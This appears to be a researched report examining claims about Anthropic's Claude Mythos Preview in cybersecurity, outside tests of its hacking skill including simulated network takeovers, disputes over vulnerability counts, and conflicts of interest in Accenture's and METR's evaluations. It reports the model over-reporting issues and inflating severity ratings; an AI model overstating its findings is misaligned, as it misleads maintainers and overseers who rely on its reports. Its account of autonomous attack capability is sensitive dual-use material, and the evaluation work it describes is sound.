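For about the first five weeks, partners' agreements included confidentiality terms. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) reproduces a letter in which Gottheimer complained that partners could not warn other organisations about flaws they had found. He thought a hospital with access to Mythos, for example, should be able to alert smaller hospitals that used the same software.

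Anthropic gave a different account of where the terms came from. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that Glasswing never had a specific non-disclosure agreement. The spokesperson said partners had asked for confidentiality because they were sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. That is believable, since few companies want to publish the holes in their own products. But Anthropic could have met that need by promising to keep partners' secrets, without limiting what the partners themselves could say.

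In the week before 18 May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. They could share them with other companies, regulators, maintainers, the press or the public, as long as they followed the usual rules for responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities. None of the terms that Anthropic or Gottheimer described required a partner to get approval for its statements. A partner that has said nothing may be waiting for patches or may prefer not to discuss its security.

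Cloudflare showed that a partner could criticise the model. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* reports that Cloudflare's chief security officer published a post on 18 May praising Mythos's ability to combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit. In a harsher press release about the same work, Cloudflare said that Mythos had "an inherent bias toward over-reporting potential issues" and left human reviewers with a heavy burden.

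Four days later, Anthropic mentioned Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs in an update and reported that Cloudflare's team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. It left out the complaint about over-reporting. Both statements may be accurate if the false-alarm rate refers to findings that had already passed through Cloudflare's filters. Cloudflare had published both, but anyone who read only Anthropic's update would have seen just the favourable one.

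Cloudflare also had its own interests. In a later post, it summed up its argument by saying that the architecture around a vulnerability matters more than the speed of the patch. Whether or not that is right, it is a convenient conclusion for Cloudflare, which sells services that stand between attackers and its customers' systems.

### OpenAI's programme and credits

OpenAI began a similar scheme two months before Glasswing. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026), OpenAI offered fewer restrictions on security work to users who proved their identity, and committed $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws. It kept an invitation-only route for researchers who needed more powerful or less restricted models.

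OpenAI presented its approach as more open. A week after Glasswing's launch, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised to extend OpenAI's own access scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted to replace case-by-case choices with objective checks that would be automated over time. Such rules would leave a developer less room to favour friendly users. But OpenAI still wrote the rules, and it limited its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted.

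Two days later OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participants, including Cloudflare and the Glasswing launch partners Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. A company with access to both developers' models has less to lose by criticising either one, but it may still want to avoid offending both. A security vendor also has reason to emphasise the power of AI in general.

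The early recipients of OpenAI's credits included two security research firms, Calif and Trail of Bits. Calif had also worked with Anthropic, and VulnCheck attributed ten of the CVE entries it counted to such outside collaborations. Few groups have the skill to do this work, so the same names appear in both developers' programmes. OpenAI separately gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. Glasswing partners, by contrast, had the job of repairing their own software.

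By June OpenAI had grouped its security work under the name Daybreak. It announced in *Daybreak* (2026) that security companies, again including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, could build its models into their products. It was also paying researchers to work directly with more than 30 open-source projects, checking flaws and patches before they reached the maintainers. This addressed the problem that had slowed Anthropic's disclosures, but a developer was again paying the researchers.

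In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak into Blue and Red tiers for approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. The following month, OpenAI committed $1 billion to helping essential services, as announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. That sum covers subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's $100 million in credits.

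Who does the counting also matters for OpenAI's published totals. OpenAI reported in June that Codex Security, its tool for finding and fixing flaws, had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed. An automatic process had judged more than 500,000 to be fixed, and OpenAI put this larger figure in its graphic.

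## Tests of Claude Mythos Preview from outside Project Glasswing

Outside Project Glasswing, a British government institute and a company that sells penetration tests used Mythos Preview, and the open-source project curl received a scan of its code. A competitor tried to match the model's best-known findings with much cheaper models. These testers all had interests of their own, but different ones, so a result that several of them reached is unlikely to come from a single bias.

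### The AI Security Institute's attack simulations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is publicly funded and has no product to sell. Anthropic gave it early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI had tested models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models. It still needs Anthropic's permission to test the company's future models before release.

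AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time, with up to 50 million tokens for each attempt.

AISI also tested Mythos Preview on simulated attacks against whole networks. It built a practice company network called The Last Ones, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It never completed Cooling Tower, a practice network built around industrial equipment.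 However, it got stuck in that network's ordinary computer systems, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial ones.

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but not how often it succeeds. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent.

AISI acknowledged that the simulation gave the model network access from the start, had no security staff or defensive software, and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Repeated attempts may also help less against active defenders. With a 30 per cent chance of success each time, five independent attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success, but on a real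 network the first failure might alert the defenders and end the attack.

### Two versions under one name

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview had the same score in AISI's first test.

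Epoch AI explains that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version that Glasswing participants received was much stronger. Some outside testers had used the early version, so people who disagreed about whether Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 were sometimes discussing different versions.

AISI's April figures seem to understate the capabilities of the version the partners had. The developer's control over which version AISI tested therefore probably made the result less flattering, although such control could easily have the opposite effect. The size of the improvement between versions is uncertain. If two models were equally good at The Last Ones and each succeeded about half the time, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The new success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the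 later version was stronger.

### XBOW's comparison with older and cheaper models

XBOW sells penetration tests in which AI agents attack a customer's live website to find its weaknesses. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited XBOW to assess the model about two months before the company published its results on 12 May. XBOW may therefore have used the early version. Ziegler does not say whether Anthropic paid for the work or supplied free usage. Ziegler does write that XBOW could "finally share" its findings, which suggests that the company had agreed to wait before publishing.

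For its main benchmark, XBOW collected open-source applications with known vulnerabilities and froze each one at the flawed version. A model passed a case only if it found the vulnerability and proved that it could exploit it within 80 actions. XBOW ran the model inside its own scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, divides up the job and checks the results.

Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55 per cent fewer when both models could also read the source code. These percentages can make the increase in vulnerabilities found sound larger than it is. If Opus 4.6 had found 80 of 100 vulnerabilities, 42 per cent fewer misses would mean that Mythos Preview found about 88, a tenth more. The vulnerabilities were already known, so a newer model may have read about more of them in training.

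The comparison with GPT-5.5 was closer and depended on the budget. Mythos Preview was the most accurate model XBOW tested for the same number of tokens, but it was not the best for the same estimated cost, because another model could make more attempts for the same money. For example, if an expensive model succeeds 30 per cent of the time and a model at a fifth of the price succeeds 10 per cent of the time, five independent attempts with the cheaper model cost the same as one attempt with the expensive model and give a 41 per cent chance of at least one success.

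One of XBOW's conclusions reflects its own interests. XBOW found that removing the live website hurt results more than removing the source code, and Ziegler links this finding directly to the value of XBOW's product. The benchmark favours that result because a model must prove that its attack works, which is much easier on a live site.

But XBOW also published results less favourable to Anthropic. Mythos Preview tended to exaggerate the practical importance of its findings. When asked whether a script was safe to run against a customer's site, it was right 77.8 per cent of the time, compared with 81.2 per cent for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1 per cent, though XBOW had tuned the instructions for it.

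### What curl's maintainers received

curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer to use Mythos Preview through Alpha-Omega, one of the open-source security projects that Anthropic had funded. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, recounts signing a contract and waiting for weeks without getting access. Someone who already had it eventually ran the scan and sent curl the report. Anthropic and Alpha-Omega provided the model and tools.

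The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, judged another to be an ordinary bug, and judged the other three to be false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already covered. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing". Earlier AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg acknowledged that those tools had easier bugs to find, that this was a single codebase, and that AI tools in general were far better than older code scanners. curl's developers also have an interest in the result, because they sell support contracts and benefit from a reputation for secure code.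 Stenberg later published the full report, so others can judge it.

SecurityWeek suggested that the scan's results might reflect curl's security more than the model's limits. That is probably part of the explanation, but curl did have more flaws to find. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 26 June 2026 announced a release that fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had missed some of these unless curl's developers introduced nearly all of them in the seven weeks after the scan. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced another 22 for October, including a rare one of high severity.

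However, this was a single scan, while many people were looking for security flaws in curl. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), curl was getting more than one security report a day by late May, double the 2025 rate. Many researchers were using their own AI tools, and each could try different instructions or focus on a different part of the code.

### Forty-one real problems, five vulnerabilities

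curl got a larger sample of Anthropic's work in November, after joining OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects on its own computers. Anthropic does not appear to say which model it uses. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the first batch contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low and one medium. curl's maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs at all, and the last was so wrong that following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

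These figures help reconcile curl's experience with Anthropic's published accuracy. By November, the security firms Anthropic engaged had confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they had reviewed. At curl, 41 of the 45 reports (91 per cent) identified a real problem, but only 11 per cent identified a vulnerability. A reviewer checking only whether the reported faults exist would therefore approve most of curl's reports, even though a maintainer would reject most of them because an attacker could not plausibly use the faults.

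The gap at curl may be unusually wide, because its maintainers had recently raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability and the project had fewer serious bugs left after fixing hundreds reported with AI. Even so, ordinary bugs made up 80 per cent of this batch, compared with only about 43 per cent of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in the year.

### Small models shown the flawed code

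Stanislav Fort's company, AISLE, sells an AI system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities, so it competes with Anthropic for customers and credit. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased at launch, isolated the relevant code, and asked other models to assess it. AISLE did not need Anthropic's permission for its tests because the vulnerabilities were published and anyone could download or rent the models.

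AISLE tested eight models on the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had made its leading example. All eight found it, including the smallest, which cost $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied more on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. One small open model gave a complete explanation, several gave partial ones, and another classified the code as sound.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after the code had been fixed. Fort repeated the test, running six models three times each on both the vulnerable and the repaired code, and published the results. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only one model was right in every run.

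False alarms matter much more when a model searches a whole codebase than when it is tested on one function, the small block of code that AISLE showed each model. If a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain a vulnerability, a model that flagged every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones would raise about 6,670 alarms, of which 10 would be real. Most code would cause fewer mistakes than the repaired FreeBSD function, which is unusually hard to judge because it closely resembles the flawed one. But even with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the 10 real vulnerabilities would be mixed in with about 200 false alarms.

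Finding vulnerabilities requires deciding where to look, and some are visible only when several files are read together. AISLE had already decided where its models should look, and some of its prompts hinted at the problem. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to "distinguishing a needle from a single straw". Fort accepted that the results were an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, and did not claim that they could find and exploit the flaws unaided.

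Fort argues that a well-built scaffold can do the narrowing and filtering, so more of the value lies in the scaffold than in the model. AISLE's record is better evidence for this than its test on isolated functions. The company had more than 180 CVE entries across over 30 projects, including 15 in the encryption library OpenSSL, and it says its best results came from models other than Anthropic's. People can clearly find serious vulnerabilities without Mythos Preview. But AISLE did not run the two systems on the same code, so it is unclear whether people could find as many without Mythos Preview for the same effort.

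### Who gets credit for a vulnerability

Outsiders can check Anthropic's work against public records without access to the model. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) traced 126 published CVE entries to Anthropic's findings by late July. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, gains attention from such counts, but others can repeat them. By 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard listed 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub. These figures overlap because one flaw can have both a CVE record and an advisory, and both figures include flaws found by other Claude models.

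A CVE entry that credits Anthropic does not show that Anthropic alone found the flaw, or that it found it first. One OpenSSL entry that VulnCheck counted in April credits two AISLE researchers as well as one from Anthropic. Garrity also describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. The organisations that issue CVE entries also differ in how they fill in the credits.

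Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. Delays in reporting made such cases more likely, because other researchers were searching the same projects. After nearly five months, maintainers had been told about fewer than 10 per cent of the suspected flaws.

AISLE publishes its own favourable tally. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three CVE entries each for AISLE and Anthropic in one FreeBSD release cycle, after FreeBSD had patched the flaws from Anthropic's launch. Fort also cites a University of California, Berkeley academic project that ranks AISLE first in three of its eight categories. The FreeBSD tally depends on the project and period chosen, and Fort acknowledges that both companies may have findings they cannot yet publish.

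Garrity's later check also found that Anthropic's dashboard reported 421 patched findings while its ledger showed 202. Some of the differences between the lists may arise because Anthropic withholds a flaw's public identifiers until its disclosure period ends. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and had not reviewed it enough. Garrity also doubted the published accuracy rate because 245 entries had been withdrawn, more than the number fixed, though a withdrawn entry is not necessarily a false alarm.

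### Why honest testers got different answers

These disagreements could arise even if every tester were honest, because the order in which people use their tools affects how many vulnerabilities each tool finds. Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities, and an older tool has a 60 per cent chance of finding each one, while a newer tool has a 70 per cent chance. If the older tool goes first, it would find about 60. The newer tool would then find about 28 of the remaining 40, fewer than half as many, even though it is better. curl's developers had used several AI tools before the Mythos scan, while many other projects had used none.

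A model's results can also vary between runs. Tenable, a security company that took part in Glasswing, reported in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that the same prompt produced different numbers of issues and different severity ratings. A single scan therefore finds fewer issues than several scans combined. AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so a tester who could afford fewer tokens would have measured weaker performance.

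Severity ratings depend on who assigns them. curl's team chooses among four levels by its own judgement and rejects the numerical scoring system that many others use. Garrity found that, of the findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude called 91.5 per cent high or critical and maintainers 51.3 per cent. Maintainers know how people use their software, but they may be reluctant to call their own mistakes serious. Garrity's comparison suggests that maintainers would count fewer serious flaws than the nearly 3,900 Anthropic projected, but it does not refute that projection, which already allowed for downgrades by outside firms.

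### Which claims held up

Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than the company's earlier models is well supported. AISI and XBOW, which have different interests and used different tasks, both found it ahead of Opus 4.6. However, both needed Anthropic's permission to test the model, and nobody knows what a tester refused by Anthropic would have found.

Schneier on Security called it "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, which goes further than the evidence allows. The objection is more reasonable for GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos in some tests and could cost less for the same result. AISLE's experiments are also evidence against the idea that finding such flaws requires a restricted model, although they do not show that small models can carry out a whole search.

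AISI's results support the warning about autonomous attacks only for weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. Evidence from actual attacks is limited. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. This share is a poor measure of how dangerous the flaws were, because defenders may have fixed many of them before attackers could exploit them.

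Patches and published advisories confirm that the model found real flaws in open-source software. The high accuracy rate is a credible measure of how many reported faults exist, but curl's experience shows that far fewer of them may be vulnerabilities. Both the outside firms and the maintainers judged Claude's severity ratings too high.

Outsiders still cannot check the reported total of more than 10,000 serious flaws in partners' software. Epoch AI found that 21 major organisations published over 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity CVE entries in June as in their record month before the launch. The rise is consistent with a large effect from AI, but OpenAI was running a similar effort, and Epoch notes that greater interest in finding bugs may explain part of the increase. No outsider has repeated the comparison under equal conditions to check the claim that some partners found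 bugs ten times as fast.

Wider access to later models has made it easier to check new claims, but has helped less with old ones. curl has been able to publish each OSS-Scanner report with its maintainers' verdict, so anyone can now dispute a particular finding. Rerunning the early Glasswing scans with a newer model would not reliably test the original claims, because the model may have learned about the flaws from published fixes. Checking the partners' total would require their original reports and a record of which ones their engineers confirmed.

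## Accenture as Anthropic's paid evaluator

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, Anthropic announced that Accenture would be its first. Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms, would evaluate Anthropic's frontier models from inside the company, and Anthropic would pay for the work. Accenture already used Anthropic's models on a large scale and helped sell them to other businesses, so it had an interest in the product's success as well as in the fee.

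### What the companies agreed

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the evaluation work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the plan covers red-teaming, tests of safeguards, and alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's. They could observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and ask staff directly, for example, whether anyone had raised a concern and how managers responded.

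Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) called these sums commitments, but Anthropic used the weaker word "expect". Neither sum is the fee Anthropic will pay for the evaluations. Accenture may spend its share on recruiting and training, for example, and the companies have not disclosed the fee.

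Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government money would be better, but that it would pay directly because neither source existed. This is a fair reason for paying an evaluator, but it does not explain why the evaluator should be a company that also sells Claude.

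### The business they already shared

The two companies were working together by 2024, when they and Amazon Web Services planned to train more than 1,400 Accenture engineers as specialists in Anthropic's models. On 9 December 2025 they announced that they would form the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice with its own teams for bringing Claude to Accenture's clients. They would also train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, roughly 4 per cent of the company's workforce. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers would also get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Amodei called Anthropic's largest deployment to date.

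The companies also planned joint products. One would help heads of IT departments adopt Claude Code and measure the savings. Others were for banks, insurers, healthcare companies and public bodies, whose strict rules on security and oversight give them particular reason to read a safety evaluation before they buy. Accenture and Anthropic would both fund a "Claude Center of Excellence" inside Accenture to design more such products.

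Anthropic and Accenture did not disclose the financial terms. *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership* (Szkutak, 2025) reported that Accenture had confirmed the partnership would last three years. It should therefore expire around the end of 2028, less than halfway through the five years over which the companies expect to build up evaluation. Accenture may then have to negotiate a new sales partnership with Anthropic while evaluating its models.

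Accenture has other AI suppliers. It had announced a similar deal with OpenAI eight days earlier, according to Business Insider's *Accenture struck a deal with Anthropic*. In October 2026, it began offering US federal agencies teams of engineers to build AI agents on Google's Gemini models, according to Morningstar's *Accenture, Google Team Up on Agentic AI Capabilities for Federal Agencies* (2026).

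### Fees, consulting and the next developer

The evaluation fee gives Accenture the usual incentive to seek repeat work, but that incentive is probably weak for the company as a whole. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion in its 2025 financial year.

Faculty would notice the loss far more, as would the managers who had built a team around one client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's accounts until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001, was in a similar position. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but was the biggest client of the Houston office that did the audit.

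Accenture's consulting business may matter more than its evaluation fee, and could influence it even if Anthropic never reacted to a report. If Accenture found that Claude's safeguards were easy to get round, a bank might cancel a Claude project that Accenture was about to carry out. Suppose, for illustration, that Accenture makes $100 million a year in profit from projects built on Claude and $20 million from evaluating Anthropic. A report that led clients to cancel projects producing a tenth of that $100 million would cost Accenture $10 million a year, half as much as losing the whole evaluation contract. If Accenture kept 60 per cent of the cancelled work by moving clients to OpenAI's or Google's models at the same profit, the loss would fall to $4 million. Its partnerships with other AI developers therefore reduce its incentive to protect Claude but don't remove it.

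Paying Faculty from a government or industry fund would not change this calculation, because Accenture would still lose the cancelled projects. Anthropic says it would prefer such a fund, but the fund would only replace the fee and would not affect Accenture's consulting business.

Consulting also gives Accenture some reasons to be candid. If it vouched for Claude and Claude then exposed a hospital's patient records, Accenture could lose the hospital as a client and perhaps face a lawsuit. Consultants also make money by fixing problems, which gives Accenture a reason to report the ones it can fix. The most convenient finding for Accenture might be that Claude is safe if a company sets it up carefully, since Accenture sells that service. This may well be true, but readers should see evidence for it.

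Anthropic and Accenture both plan similar work with others, according to a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic and Accenture to partner in frontier AI models evaluation* (2026). The effect on Accenture depends on what other developers want from an evaluator. A developer that needs to convince sceptical customers would value an evaluator known for having been hard on Anthropic, while one that mainly wants to avoid trouble would see that record as a reason to hire somebody else. More such clients would reduce Accenture's dependence on Anthropic, but not its dependence on developers as a group.

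Reuters reported that Accenture's shares rose 7 per cent in extended trading after the announcement. Investors evidently saw the agreement as good for business, though it is unclear from the share price whether they were thinking of fees from Anthropic, work from its rivals or closer ties to Claude.

### What financial auditors may not sell

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after Enron and other scandals. The Act bars a public company's auditor from selling it certain other services, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial computer systems. Other services need advance approval from the company's audit committee, whose independent directors also appoint the auditor and set its pay. The European Union has its own list of banned services for the auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. It also caps fees for permitted services at 70 per cent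 of the average audit fee over the previous three years.

These limits apply to what an auditor sells to its client, but Accenture mainly buys from Anthropic and sells alongside it. A closer comparison is a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, which bars auditors from direct business relationships with the companies they audit, except as ordinary customers. If the rule applied to AI evaluation, Accenture's developers could probably keep using Claude Code on normal terms, but the joint business group and the shared investment would almost certainly break it.

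The SEC enforced the rule in a similar case in 2004, when one of its judges barred Ernst & Young from taking on new public-company audit clients for six months because of its dealings with PeopleSoft. While auditing PeopleSoft, Ernst & Young had sold a product that contained PeopleSoft's software and promoted its own consultants as experts at installing PeopleSoft's systems. Because the case was about independence, the SEC did not need to show that PeopleSoft's accounts were wrong.

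No such law covers AI evaluators, and Accenture is not an accounting firm, although it began as Andersen's consulting arm and separated in 2000. It is also uncertain how much harm the banned services did. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that paid their auditors relatively more for non-audit services. But DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that such fees made auditors less willing to warn that a client might go out of business.

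Part of the case for a ban is that investors cannot watch an auditor decide whether to accept a doubtful figure, so the law removes an obvious reason for suspicion. Readers of an embedded evaluator's report are in a worse position, because financial auditors at least work to published standards.

A ban would also be more likely to drive away large firms in AI than in accounting. Public companies must buy an audit every year, so an accounting firm that gives up consulting for a client still has a steady market for its audits, but an AI developer can stop buying evaluations at any time. If evaluators had to give up all other business with developers, large consultancies might well choose the consulting and leave the evaluations to nonprofits and small specialist firms.

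A narrower rule could let Accenture sell Claude but keep Faculty's evaluators out of that business. The companies have not disclosed enough to show whether the current agreement already includes such a rule.

### The missing terms

Neither company has said who can end the contract, for what reasons or with how much notice. If Anthropic's managers can cancel it at will, Accenture has to consider their reaction to every report. It would have less to fear if the contract ran for a fixed term and only independent directors could end it early. For the same reason, a fixed annual fee would be safer than payment for a series of small projects that Anthropic approved one at a time.

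It is also unclear how far Accenture separates the evaluators from the people who sell Claude. The business group has its own teams, which provides some separation. But separate teams offer little protection if both groups report to an executive whose bonus depends on Claude sales, or if an evaluator's next promotion is into the business group. It would help to know who sets the evaluators' pay and whether anyone in sales can read a draft report.

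The same separation protects Anthropic's trade secrets, which matters because Accenture also builds products on OpenAI's and Google's models. Anthropic presumably negotiated strict confidentiality terms, but a broad clause can also stop an evaluator from explaining a bad result.

The largest gap is in the terms for publication. The companies have not explained whether Accenture can publish without Anthropic's approval, what Anthropic may remove, or whether Accenture may tell readers that something was removed. METR, a nonprofit that also evaluates Anthropic, has clearer terms. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic could redact non-public information and that METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

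### Reasons to choose Accenture anyway

Accenture's size is an advantage. The nonprofits that specialise in this work could not soon staff embedded teams at every frontier company. With hundreds of thousands of employees, Accenture can recruit quickly, work in many countries and keep a team in place for years. It can also contribute its own money, which few nonprofits could do on this scale.

Accenture is also used to keeping secrets, because it has a substantial cybersecurity business and its staff routinely work inside companies that compete with one another. That experience matters to a developer about to let outsiders see how it trains its models. It does not by itself qualify anyone to judge whether a model has hidden goals, so the evaluation depends heavily on the specialists at Faculty.

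Anthropic put more weight on Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. A laboratory test might show that a model resists a malicious instruction in a chat window, while a company's system lets the same model read thousands of emails, any of which could contain such an instruction. Accenture's consultants set up these systems and see how they fail. That is a good reason to consult them, but they gain that knowledge through the same business that creates the conflict. Anthropic could get some of the benefit by having Accenture supply realistic test cases to an evaluator that doesn't sell Claude.

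Anthropic also has evaluators other than Accenture, including METR, which takes no fee. If two groups examine the same question and only one finds a serious problem, the other will have to explain why it did not. This check works only where their access overlaps and both can publish their findings.

Anthropic was also open about the payment and its drawbacks, unlike OpenAI and Epoch AI when they launched FrontierMath. But readers cannot tell how large the conflict is, because the size of the fee and the value of the consulting business are undisclosed.

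### October's narrower terms

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed Accenture among its evaluators, along with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. It announced employee-like access only for METR. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. This appears to include Accenture, although Anthropic had announced its appointment a month earlier as a step towards embedded evaluation. Anthropic may intend to widen Accenture's access as the work develops, but Accenture, which has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic, is currently on weaker terms than METR, which has no such partnership.

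In the same update, Anthropic said an independent evaluator should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole could survive losing Anthropic's business. Its reliance on Claude Code is harder to judge, since tens of thousands of developers may use it every day, but rival tools exist. Accenture could therefore pass a test of dependence but fail the SEC's stricter test, under which a joint business disqualifies an auditor even if the auditor could easily manage without it.

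Accenture does not appear to have published any findings about Anthropic's models by early December 2026. That is not suspicious after less than three months, particularly for a new kind of work, but it means nobody outside the two companies can yet compare Accenture's judgement with METR's.

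## METR inside Anthropic: no fee, but withheld evidence

Unlike Accenture, METR takes no fee from Anthropic and does not sell Claude. On 5 November 2026 it published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on data and interviews from inside the company. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Without that evidence, readers depend heavily on METR's judgement, so it matters whether METR has reasons other than money to favour Anthropic.

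### Eleven weeks at the company

Anthropic says Claude increasingly helps it develop new versions of Claude. If this speeds up research, the company could have less time to find dangerous behaviour in one model before building a stronger one. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff.

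METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews. It did the work of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of work for one person.

The team saw information that developers rarely show outsiders. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in those stages, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds staffing data and employee surveys, but notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

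METR therefore worked largely with data Anthropic supplied. It could compare records and ask staff about discrepancies, but it would have had more trouble noticing a record that nobody had mentioned.

### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

The main calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared two growth rates:

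acceleration = yearly growth since October 2025 / yearly growth from March 2024 to October 2025

The result was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this estimate, Anthropic's models improved roughly as much in the past year as they had in two years of the earlier period.

The interval covers the uncertainty in one method of analysis. Other methods gave results from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, it suggested, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the 1.4 may be less reliable.

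METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes this view to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. They drew on several kinds of evidence rather than the formula alone. Their judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, and Lorica points out that progress on messier work could be different.

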